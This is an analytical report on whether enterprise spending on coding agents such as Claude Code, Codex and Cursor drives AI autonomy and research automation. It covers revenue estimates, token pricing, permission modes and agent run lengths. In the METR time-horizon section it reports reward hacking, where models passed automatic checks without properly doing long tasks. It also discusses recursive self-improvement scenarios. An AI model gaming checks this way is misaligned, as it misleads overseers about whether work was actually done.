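# Enterprise spending on coding agents as a driver of AI autonomy

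## What are coding agents, and what is claimed about the money spent on them?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs software over many steps towards a goal, using the result of each step to choose the next. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. Software engineers were the first to use AI agents at scale, and their employers now spend substantial amounts on them. Some take this spending as evidence that businesses are paying for AI that acts on its own, in the field closest to AI research. On this view, the reluctance of hospitals or banks to let AI act alone does little to slow the technology down. Others expect the same spending to produce AI that customers can control.

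### From a model to an agent

Each of these tools runs on a model, a very large neural network that takes in text and computes a likely continuation. The network processes text and code in small units called tokens, which companies also use to measure and bill AI use. Companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are usually called laboratories. They train a model by using software to adjust the network's billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about the coming years, describes three stages of training. The network first learns to predict roughly an internet's worth of text, then learns to follow instructions, and is then trained on hard tasks. For code, this last stage can use a verifiable reward, a training signal computed by an automatic check, such as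 whether a program passes its tests.

Running a finished model, called inference, is a separate job from training it. Laboratories therefore have to divide their computing capacity between serving compute, which runs finished models for customers, and research compute, which is used to train models, run experiments and serve the laboratory's own staff.

A model on its own can only produce text. To make an agent, engineers connect it to a program that provides tools for searching files, editing them and running commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool request. If it returns a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns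 a final message to the user.

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges for delivery twice. The programmer's only input is one sentence asking an agent to fix it. The agent searches the project for code that mentions delivery charges and reads the files it finds. It plans to reproduce the fault, find the second charge and remove it. It runs the shop's automated tests, and one fails because the charge is 10 instead of 5. The agent finds that two functions add the same fee, so it deletes one of the additions and runs the tests again. A different test now fails because gift orders depended on the deleted line. The agent reads the error, restores the line for gift orders only and runs the tests a third time. They pass, and the agent reports what it changed.

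Bolin notes that a single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, each of which adds to the text the model has to process. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so both Codex and Claude Code compress the history when it gets too long. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that instructions from early in a session can get lost this way, which has some bearing on how long anyone would want to leave an agent alone.

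### Supervision, autonomy and time horizon

Code completion, an older kind of tool, proposes the next few lines while a programmer types, often from the open file alone, and the programmer accepts or ignores each proposal. A supervised agent runs the full loop, but a person approves its actions or checks each result before asking for the next thing. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends this turn-by-turn style for shorter tasks that aren't on a regular schedule. An unattended agent works for a long stretch before a person checks the result, and it may run in the background or direct other agents. Gartner's *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* describes a market that has moved from completion to agents that plan, delegate and work in parallel.

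Whether a coding agent works supervised or unattended often depends on a setting. In manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's approval before it edits a file or runs a command. In auto mode, a classifier, a program that sorts actions by risk, reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without user input. When Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, users had to approve each action by default. By late November, according to Anthropic, current versions started in auto mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor. A user who approves nothing may still be watching and stop the agent when something looks wrong.

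Autonomy is how long and how consequentially an agent acts without a person approving or correcting its steps. Both duration and consequences matter, because an agent that sends meeting reminders for a week risks little, while one that changes a live payment system may do damage within a minute. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues similarly score two attributes, impact and oversight, by inspecting the code that runs the agent. Anthropic adds that autonomy depends on how the user supervises the agent and how the product works, as well as on the model. The same model can therefore have much less autonomy in a bank than in a start-up.

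A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, commonly reports it at 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself might need only twenty minutes. The tests measure what a model can do with no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas autonomy is what people actually let it do. Anthropic cites a finding that horizons have lately doubled about every four months, but this does not by itself show that businesses now leave agents alone for longer.

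### The argument in six steps

1. Businesses pay heavily for coding agents.
2. More and more, they pay for long stretches of work without supervision.
3. Their payments fund the development of new models.
4. The payments also direct that development: laboratories train for autonomous coding because it sells.
5. Skill at autonomous coding carries over to AI research, much of which consists of writing software and running experiments with it.
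6. So caution among buyers in law, medicine or finance does not slow AI development overall.

The argument matters mainly because of the carry-over to research. If it occurs, businesses that buy a better programming tool are also helping to pay for AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems. The most extreme form of this is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps design and build the next.

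### The opposing view

A business that uses an agent is responsible for what the agent does. If the agent deletes a database or leaks customers' records, the business cannot satisfy a regulator by citing the supplier's benchmark scores. Buyers therefore want systems that behave reliably, keep records an auditor can read and stay within set limits. On this view, commercial pressure makes AI more controllable as it grows more capable, because laboratories need business customers and would lose contracts to less capable competitors if their own agents were erratic.

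Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this case. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports his argument that enterprises want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the world needs such models anyway to avoid disaster. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that the company's safety mission appeals to corporate customers worried about security and compliance. Both men have a commercial interest in this claim. But Gartner also reports that visibility, control and governance become harder for buyers as the number of agents grows, and Claude Code has features a cautious buyer would want. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, and organisations can set their own rules about which commands need permission.

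Both sides assume that customers' money steers development. They disagree about what customers want, and customers may want both things. Auto mode is a safety control that in practice reduces the number of actions people approve. Greater reliability similarly lets an agent do more on its own. In a crude model, an agent must get n steps right in a row and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It finishes the task with probability pⁿ, so its chance of success falls to 50% at n = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. A buyer who pays only for fewer mistakes therefore also gets an agent that can go ten times as far. Real agents catch and repair some of their errors, so the exact numbers mean little, but greater reliability probably does let them complete longer tasks. Bounds and audit trails, however, need not lengthen an agent's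 runs, and the opposing view is strongest where buyers will give up capability to get them.

### Who has published which steps

Nobody seems to have published all six parts of the list above. They come from different writers, some of whom would dispute the parts next to their own.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, presents the most direct version of the claim that coding ability carries over to AI research. Its fictional laboratory, OpenBrain, trains models to be good at AI research, and they master coding before the other parts of the work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the forecast: in 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and an "intelligence explosion" follows. The authors have since moved their median dates back. Customers play little part in the scenario. OpenBrain automates research to beat China and its American rivals,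 and it keeps its strongest models in-house for that purpose. This supports step 5 and counts against step 4.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, makes the same connection from inside a real laboratory, using data on the company's own use of Claude. It describes a progression from chatbots whose code snippets people copied by hand, to agents that edited whole files, to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It does not attribute this progression to what customers buy.

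Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for its public share offering, comes closer to describing the whole chain. In the amended version, quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company says that each version of Claude helps build the next and that the compute it devotes to internal use "compounds these gains". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) interprets recursive self-improvement as the core business plan, without which the company says it will lose to its rivals. A prospectus is meant to attract investors, who may like this story, but the filing also concedes that using AI to build AI could pose a considerable safety risk.

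Other steps have scattered support. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* attributes Claude Code's success with large firms to its handling of multistep work, which fits step 2. SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, expects Anthropic to invest its margins in new models, as step 3 requires. For step 4, Analytics India Magazine reports that Amodei said the company optimises its models specifically for business uses, with coding prominent among them.

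Caution in other sectors has been written about least. Anthropic notes that people can test code by running it, but checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take real effort, so trust there could grow more slowly. Favaro and Clark separately imagine a future in which slow institutions set the pace for most people "even if the laboratory upstream runs at the speed of compute". These two points make up much of step 6, but neither text contains the conclusion that cautious buyers have no effect on the laboratories' pace.

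### What would make each step fail

Whether businesses spend heavily on coding agents depends partly on how revenue is counted. Companies often quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year and can differ a good deal from what they book over a year. Spending could also be heavy today but fall short later. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, warns that enterprise coding may plateau or fragment across specialised tools.

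Heavy spending on coding agents does not necessarily mean spending on autonomy. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay per token. A firm's bill can rise just as fast from many short, supervised sessions as from one agent left running overnight. Step 2 fails if most of the growth in spending comes from supervised sessions, or if buyers cut back. Forrester notes that token use can get expensive quickly and that some organisations have already cut back.

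Step 3 would fail if customers' payments went to something other than new models. Some of the money pays for the compute needed to serve customers. Sellers may also charge too little to fund new models. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, described a market in which companies sold coding agents at a discount to collect data on how people used them. If investors cover the cost of development, customers may matter mainly because they help persuade investors to pay. This weaker version of step 3 may be more accurate.

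Step 4 may reverse cause and effect. In Daily Sabah's account, Anthropic trained its models for code early and the enterprise customers followed. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Amodei gave the company's focus on coding as one reason for the growth, along with the way technology spreads through society. Fast Company Middle East suggests that revenue may not be the laboratories' main motive, because they expect coding agents to improve the models themselves. Code also comes with tests, which makes it convenient to train on regardless of who pays. If laboratories would have trained for code without customers, the payments only speed up work they had already chosen to do. Under the discounts that Latent Space described, customers can still influence that work through the data they supply.

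Skill at coding would not carry over to AI research if the hard part of research lay elsewhere. *AI 2027* and *When AI builds itself* both say that models lack "research taste", the judgement of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. *AI 2027* argues that taste is harder to train than coding because feedback takes longer to arrive and there is less data. Favaro and Clark add that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But they also argue that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents are good at. Step 5 looks more likely to fail partly than completely, since agents could speed up research a good deal while people still decide what to study.

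Step 6 can fail even if the other five hold. Anthropic has promised to buy computing capacity that it can pay for only if its revenue grows much higher, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is nearing saturation. Growth would then have to come from other sectors, and their caution would cost the laboratories money they had counted on. Cautious customers could also change the shared models if a laboratory developed controls for banks and then included them in the models everyone uses. The conclusion could still be true without business spending being the cause. A laboratory with patient investors and OpenBrain's motives would automate its research whether or not any business bought a coding agent, and caution in law or medicine would still not slow it.

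## How much do businesses spend on coding agents, and who receives it?

Businesses were spending about $34 billion a year on AI for coding by the autumn of 2026, according to the most detailed public estimate. The estimate comes from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. About 70% of the money goes to two laboratories, Anthropic and OpenAI.

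The $34.0 billion is part of what the firm calls deployment spending, the total businesses pay to use AI. This reached $176.8 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Of that, $77.3 billion went to applications, or finished products such as coding agents and chatbots. Coding was the largest category of application, followed by chatbots at $25.0 billion. Much of the remaining $100 billion or so presumably went to models that customers' own software uses through an API. The $34.0 billion may therefore leave out a bank that builds its own coding agent this way. It also includes some coding products that are not strictly agents.

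Enterprise spending on the laboratories' own coding agents, which Rojas (2026) identifies in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* as Claude Code and Codex, grew from $1 billion to $24.0 billion in a year. Spending on other vendors, led by Cursor, Cognition and Factory, also grew, rising 2.9-fold to $10.1 billion, but the laboratories overtook them.

### How Menlo Ventures reached its figures

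The firm combined a survey with a bottom-up model, which builds a total from estimates of its parts. According to the Russian article *Компании увеличили расходы на внедрение ИИ в 5,4 раза* (2026), the firm surveyed almost 400 American executives who oversee a combined total of more than $4 billion in AI spending, and also used public accounts and outside data. The same article attributes the growth mostly to average spending per organisation, which rose almost fivefold, while the share of organisations using AI rose only from 55% to 65%.

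The executives' $4 billion is a little over 2% of the $176.8 billion total, so most of the estimate depends on the model, and an outsider can't reproduce it from the survey answers. The firm also has an interest in the result. Anthropic listed it among the significant investors in its $30 billion funding round of February 2026, and a large market led by Anthropic makes that investment look good. Rojas notes that the report discloses the investment.

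The firm has also changed its figures for 2025. In December 2025 Menlo Ventures (2025) put total spending at $37 billion, with $7.3 billion for coding and developer tools. The new report puts the total at $33 billion, and its 7.7-fold growth in coding implies 2025 coding spending of about $4.4 billion. Coding spending grew 4.7-fold if measured from the older figure. A narrower definition may explain the change, since the older total included some spending on training and the older coding category included other developer tools.

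The $176.8 billion is probably closer to a run rate for September than to money that businesses had already spent, and the same would apply to the $34.0 billion for coding. In this estimate, the three largest laboratories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, receive $122.7 billion of the total. But Anthropic's revenue for the twelve months to September was only about $35 billion, according to figures that Sacra, a research company, takes from Anthropic's S-1. That would leave about $87 billion for OpenAI and Google, which is hard to believe when Menlo Ventures gives Anthropic 55% of enterprise API spending and the other two 40% combined. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which thezvi gives as $16.8 billion, comes to about $67 billion over a full year and fits those shares much better.

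Another investor's survey put OpenAI first. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 large companies for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that holds shares in OpenAI. OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Weeks earlier, Menlo Ventures had estimated OpenAI's share of the enterprise API market at 27% and Anthropic's at 40%. The surveys covered different companies and different kinds of spending, so both could be accurate, but each firm had invested in the company its survey ranked first.

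### What the sellers disclose

Companies publish very little about what individual coding products earn. In February 2026 Anthropic said Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year. Businesses accounted for over half of that revenue. Anthropic's total run rate was then $14 billion, so Claude Code brought in a little under a fifth of the total.

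Anthropic has not updated that figure, and the October S-1 gives no newer revenue for Claude Code, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code*, a page that tracks the product. This makes the estimate of $24.0 billion for Claude Code and Codex hard to check. If Claude Code had grown only as fast as Anthropic's total revenue since February, its run rate in the third quarter would have been about $12 billion, including payments from individuals. For the $24.0 billion estimate to be right, Claude Code must have grown considerably faster than the rest of the company, or Codex must earn about as much as Claude Code. Either is possible, but OpenAI does not appear to have published revenue for Codex alone, so nobody outside the companies can say which is true.

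Cursor's last known run rate, also from February, was about $2 billion, according to Amplifying's comparison with Claude Code. SpaceX has since bought the company for $60 billion in shares, a deal that Newcomer's *Two Huge Exits Show the Power of a16z’s Megafund Model* calls the largest buyout ever of a venture-backed start-up.

The most recent evidence on GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, is about customers. Copilot led the coding market in the Andreessen Horowitz survey, and The Decoder put its adoption at 70% to 74% of the companies surveyed. The most widely bought product need not take in the most money, because a company may pay a small monthly fee for every engineer's Copilot and spend far more on the few who run Claude Code all day.

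### Anthropic's customers

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, has much more information about customers, though its figures cover everything Anthropic sells. The filing is preliminary, and the company may still change it. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from just over 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). More than 1,900 of them had brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 had brought in $10 million or more, the latter figure according to ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

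These 11,900 customers provided $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, according to Sacra. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. No single customer exceeded 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the five largest made up about a quarter of it. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

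Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. On $33 billion of revenue in nine months, that is roughly $2 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* suggests that these customers probably include other AI laboratories that use Claude's answers to train their own models.

The S-1 also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that a fixed group of customers, including any who have since left, now spends about nine times what it spent a year earlier. This is an average weighted by money, so it can hide how unevenly the spending grew. If ten customers each spent $10 last year, and nine still spend $10 while the tenth now spends $810, the group's total has risen from $100 to $900. Retention is then 900%, even though nine of the ten customers spend the same as before. *Anthropic's S-1*, from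 the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, likewise warns readers to prefer medians to averages here.

Payment records suggest that AI spending is this uneven. Ramp, a corporate card company, tracks payments by more than 70,000 American businesses. Its economist found that 1% of companies account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), a repost of financial commentary. Big Technology, a newsletter, reports from Ramp's data that 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in September 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI. But a typical company's spending hardly affects the total. Venture-backed start-ups spend the most per employee, with a median of $76 a month against $7 at firms owned by private equity. Some business spending on AI is therefore money that start-ups raised from investors.

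According to Amplifying's closer account of the S-1, individual users on Claude's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the plan spent about 20 times as much, or under $1,500 a month. This 20-fold difference has been widely reported, but usually as a comparison between customer companies rather than individual users, which is roughly how IT Home, a Chinese news site, words it.

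This compares the biggest spenders in one group with the average of another, so it can't show what a typical Claude Code user spends. It also doesn't show that Claude Code caused the difference, because engineers who spend this much might have been heavy users of AI anyway. It does show how much money one person can direct to an AI lab. Fifty such engineers would spend close to $900,000 a year, almost enough to put their employer among Anthropic's 1,900 largest customers.

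### Payments that pass through other companies

Independent vendors pass on some of the $10.1 billion that businesses pay them. Cursor, for example, pays Anthropic for the tokens its users consume when they work with Claude. In 2025, Cursor and GitHub Copilot accounted for about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion run rate, according to figures that Freedom Bunker takes from VentureBeat. A Cursor employee estimated that Cursor alone had made up 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue before Claude Code came out, according to a Business Insider report quoted by Amplifying. The two figures refer to different times, and the second is one person's guess, but both suggest that Anthropic depended heavily on companies it now competes with.

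Under this arrangement, adding up the revenues of AI companies can count the same money twice. Suppose a firm pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays Anthropic $60 for the tokens the firm's engineers use. The two companies' revenues add up to $160, though the firm spent only $100. A survey of buyers avoids the problem as long as it leaves out what Cursor itself pays for models.

The laboratories' direct sales also understate their share, because independent vendors pay them for models. If those vendors passed on half of their $10.1 billion, which is only an assumption, the laboratories would receive about $29 billion of the $34.0 billion, or 85%. The true share depends on how much the vendors use cheaper models from other developers. Spending on Cursor may therefore do more to fund the laboratories' development than it appears to.

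Cloud companies are the other intermediaries. Many businesses buy Claude through Amazon or Google, which already supply their computing. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or 47%, came through these two companies. Anthropic paid them about $351 million in fees, or roughly 16% of those sales.

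When a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the fee of about $16 it pays Amazon as a marketing expense. Accountants call this gross reporting. Under net reporting, Anthropic would record only the $84 or so it keeps. If Amazon also counts the $16 as AI revenue, the two companies' figures add up to $116. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that gross reporting inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to that of companies that report net. The effect was modest in 2025, because such fees came to under 8% of Anthropic's total revenue of almost $4.6 billion. OpenAI similarly must pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, according to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*.

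Estimates of the whole AI market vary far more than this. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach (2026) counted each dollar of revenue once, and only if filings or executives' own dollar figures supported it. He estimated worldwide enterprise AI revenue at $63.2 billion to $72.5 billion. Adding up the run rates of 68 vendors gave him $100 billion to $135 billion, and Gartner's forecast for a much broader AI market was $1.478 trillion. No comparable reconciliation seems to exist for coding alone. It is fair to put spending on coding agents by late 2026 at tens of billions of dollars a year, but the $34.0 billion figure has a wide margin of error.

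### Why long runs bring in more money

Most of this money comes from charging by the token. Sellers charge one rate for input tokens, which the model reads, and a rate several times higher for output tokens, which it writes. Suppose a seller charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A short question and a long agent run would then cost the following, before any discounts.

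| | Input | Output | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One question | 2,000 tokens: $0.008 | 500 tokens: $0.010 | about 2 cents |
| One agent run | 2,000,000 tokens: $8.00 | 100,000 tokens: $2.00 | $10.00 |

The run brings in as much revenue as 550 questions. Most of its cost comes from input tokens, because the program resends the whole history at every step. Forty steps with an average history of 50,000 tokens use 2 million input tokens, even if the agent has read only a small part of the project. If each step adds the same amount of text, the total input over n steps grows in proportion to n(n + 1)/2. A run of 80 steps therefore uses almost four times as much input as a run of 40, unless the program compresses the history.

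Caching reduces this cost. The seller stores text the model has already processed and charges less when it is sent again. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price and makes up 90% of the input, the $10 run costs $3.52, still almost 200 times the price of the question. List prices can also be higher than in the example. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives $10 and $50 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's most capable models, so the same run would cost $25 before caching.

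Measured costs are in the same range. Amplifying reproduces results from June 2026 for Claude Code on 358 programming tasks. With Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, an average task took 18 minutes, used 4.8 million tokens and cost $4.62. At medium effort it took 9 minutes and cost $1.60. The highest setting cost almost three times as much and raised the score from 67.2 to 77.2. Mistakes can also raise costs, because agents use more tokens when they retry. ICONIQ's *State of AI 2026* (2026) mentions a workflow whose cost rose from a planned 10 cents a run to more than $1.50 as agents retried and corrected themselves.

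The number of questions a person can ask in a day limits how much they can spend on them. At the example prices, the $75 that an Enterprise user without Claude Code spends in a month would pay for about 4,000 questions, more than most people would type. The $1,500 that a heavy Claude Code user spends would pay for 150 agent runs, or about seven per working day. An engineer can easily start that many, especially if several agents work at once. Sellers who charge by the token therefore have a strong reason to build agents that can work for longer.

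But sellers can't simply make agents slow and wordy, because customers can compare costs. In the same tests, Claude Code scored 51.3 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at medium effort, at $1.27 per task. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model from a Chinese laboratory, it scored 50.1 at $0.35 per task. A seller gains from long runs only when the buyer finds the result worth the price of the extra tokens. Higher revenue also doesn't guarantee higher profit, since the seller has to pay for the compute used in long runs.

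Subscriptions reverse the seller's incentive. A customer on Anthropic's largest individual plan pays $200 a month, which Amplifying calculates would cover only about 43 of the test tasks at metered prices. Beyond a certain point, each further run costs the seller money without adding revenue, which gives the seller one reason to limit usage, as these plans do. But subscriptions brought Anthropic only $789 million in 2025, compared with about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by use, and Reuters reports that the company expects payment by use to remain the substantial majority of its revenue.

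## How long do businesses let coding agents work unattended?

Claude Code usually works for less than a minute before it stops because it has finished or needs something from its user. A small share of its runs last most of an hour, and some firms leave agents working overnight. Users increasingly let an agent choose and carry out its own steps, but they still tend to set the task and check the result. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which earns more when agents run for longer, and its figures don't separate businesses from individuals.

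### What models can do alone

METR's time horizons are the best-known public measure of how much a model can do without help. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert would need for each task. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

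Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a page that tracks these results, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. METR first reported about 14.5 hours but corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. It now estimates that horizons double every 129 days, with a plausible range of 104 to 158. It has published no horizon for several later models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

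METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In January, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, but only 31 of its 228 tasks were that long. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, too few hard ones remain to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

The long horizons may also be too high. In March METR estimated that correcting errors in the human working times could lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A 30% reduction would bring Opus 4.6's horizon down to about 8 hours. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than 8 hours. Some models had passed the automatic check without properly doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Horizons also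 depend on the kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

A 50% success rate is lower than most businesses would accept from an agent working alone. On a curve of this kind, a model's odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)ᵝ, where h is its 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the model reaches 80% success (odds of 4 to 1) on tasks that take a person three hours, and 99% success (odds of 99 to 1) only on tasks that take about seven minutes. The curve is unreliable at such high success rates, so the seven-minute figure is only an illustration, but it suggests why a sensible buyer might give short tasks to a model with a 12-hour horizon.

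### Permission modes, sandboxes and defaults

Two separate settings control how much an agent does without a person. A permission mode determines whether the agent has to ask before it acts. A sandbox limits what the agent can access or change, for example by blocking the network or any change to files outside the project folder. An agent in a tight sandbox can do little damage even when it works without asking.

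Codex relies mainly on a sandbox. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends letting Codex work freely inside a project folder that is under version control, which keeps earlier copies of files. Codex then asks before it changes anything elsewhere or uses the network. For folders without version control, OpenAI recommends read-only access. Users can have a second agent decide on Codex's requests for them. OpenAI turned this option on in its own setup but required Codex to stay inside the sandbox.

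Claude Code offers a wider choice of permission modes. According to Anthropic, plan mode lets the agent investigate and propose changes but not edit the project's code, while another mode lets it edit files, but not run most commands, without asking. Bypass mode skips almost all checks. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code goes back to asking the user if auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

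Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to Cursor's documentation, lists Auto-review as Cursor's default mode. According to Tech Dev Notes' copy of Cursor's page, the agent in this mode runs safe actions immediately, sandboxes terminal commands when it can and sends anything else to a classifier. Cursor describes the classifier as a best-effort guardrail, not a hard security boundary.

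The table shows what a business customer gets without changing anything, and what its administrators can change.

| Product | Default | What the agent does without asking a person | What administrators can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | Auto mode | Actions that the classifier allows | Turn off auto mode and bypass mode |
| Codex, mid-2026 | Sandbox around the project folder, network off | Reading, editing and running commands in that folder | Set different limits for different groups of users |
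| Cursor, June 2026 | Auto-review | Safe actions, commands in the sandbox and actions that the classifier allows | Set policies that users' own files can't weaken |

Anthropic loosened Claude Code's default mode later for large firms than for other customers. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for Team and individual plans, but left it optional for Enterprise customers so that administrators could review the change. Auto mode was the Enterprise default too by late November. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, an American law on health records, still start in manual mode. Banks often add their own restrictions.

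Default settings limit what agents can do with nobody present. When a script starts Claude Code without a chosen permission mode, recent versions use manual mode and refuse any action that needs approval. A firm that wants the agent to work overnight must therefore approve its actions in advance or turn on auto mode. PromptArmor, a security company, notes that new enterprise customers have access by default to the version of Codex that runs on employees' own computers.

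Some employees want coding agents to have more freedom than their company's settings allow. In *Team Admin specified auto-run whitelist*, a post on Cursor's forum, a business user complains that work repeatedly stalls while the agent waits for approval, and asks for a list of commands that administrators could approve for everyone. This is only one complaint, but it shows how a firm can pay for an agent and use much less autonomy than the product offers.

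### How long agents run before they stop

The most detailed data on run length comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which measured turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell slightly. Bloomberg's February report that some users let Claude Code work for more than 45 minutes therefore described very unusual runs.

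Rare long turns can make up a larger share of working time than of turns. Suppose 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes. The long turn is 0.1% of the turns but about 6% of the working time. Its share of the bill could be even higher, because later steps in a run cost more. Anthropic hasn't published turn lengths weighted by time or money, which would better show what customers pay for.

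Anthropic concludes that customers give its models less autonomy than the models can handle, partly because the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping when a new model came out. This suggests that growing trust and better tools played a part. But the rise could also have been smooth because customers switched to new models at different times. Short turns may be a reasonable choice for buyers who need much better than 50% reliability.

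Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to analyse who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

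People who knew their subject delegated more. Each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. The classifier rated expertise partly by the precision of users' instructions, and precise instructions may give the agent more to do before it needs help. Still, the difference suggests that longer runs don't come mainly from novices.

Both studies of Claude Code sessions covered only interactive use, where a person starts the session and can reply. Anthropic says the non-interactive use it left out of the June study is a substantial share of activity. That share probably includes the least supervised work, such as scheduled jobs and background agents. Interactive sessions are also a poor measure of parallel work, because a person can start several agents and check on each one for only a minute. The June study classified 5% of sessions as testing or as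 directing other agents and automated pipelines, but it didn't count how many agents ran at once.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its API, nearly half of them in software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of these actions. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The true shares are probably lower, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Even so, customers seem to supervise agents less closely on harder work, where approving every step takes more time.

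### How closely people check an agent's actions

Users approve fewer actions by hand as they gain experience. In the February study, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that they watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. They may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction.

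Unattended work also ends when the agent stops to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. Auto mode now discourages some of these questions, so turns may have become longer since the study even if people's trust in the agent hasn't changed.

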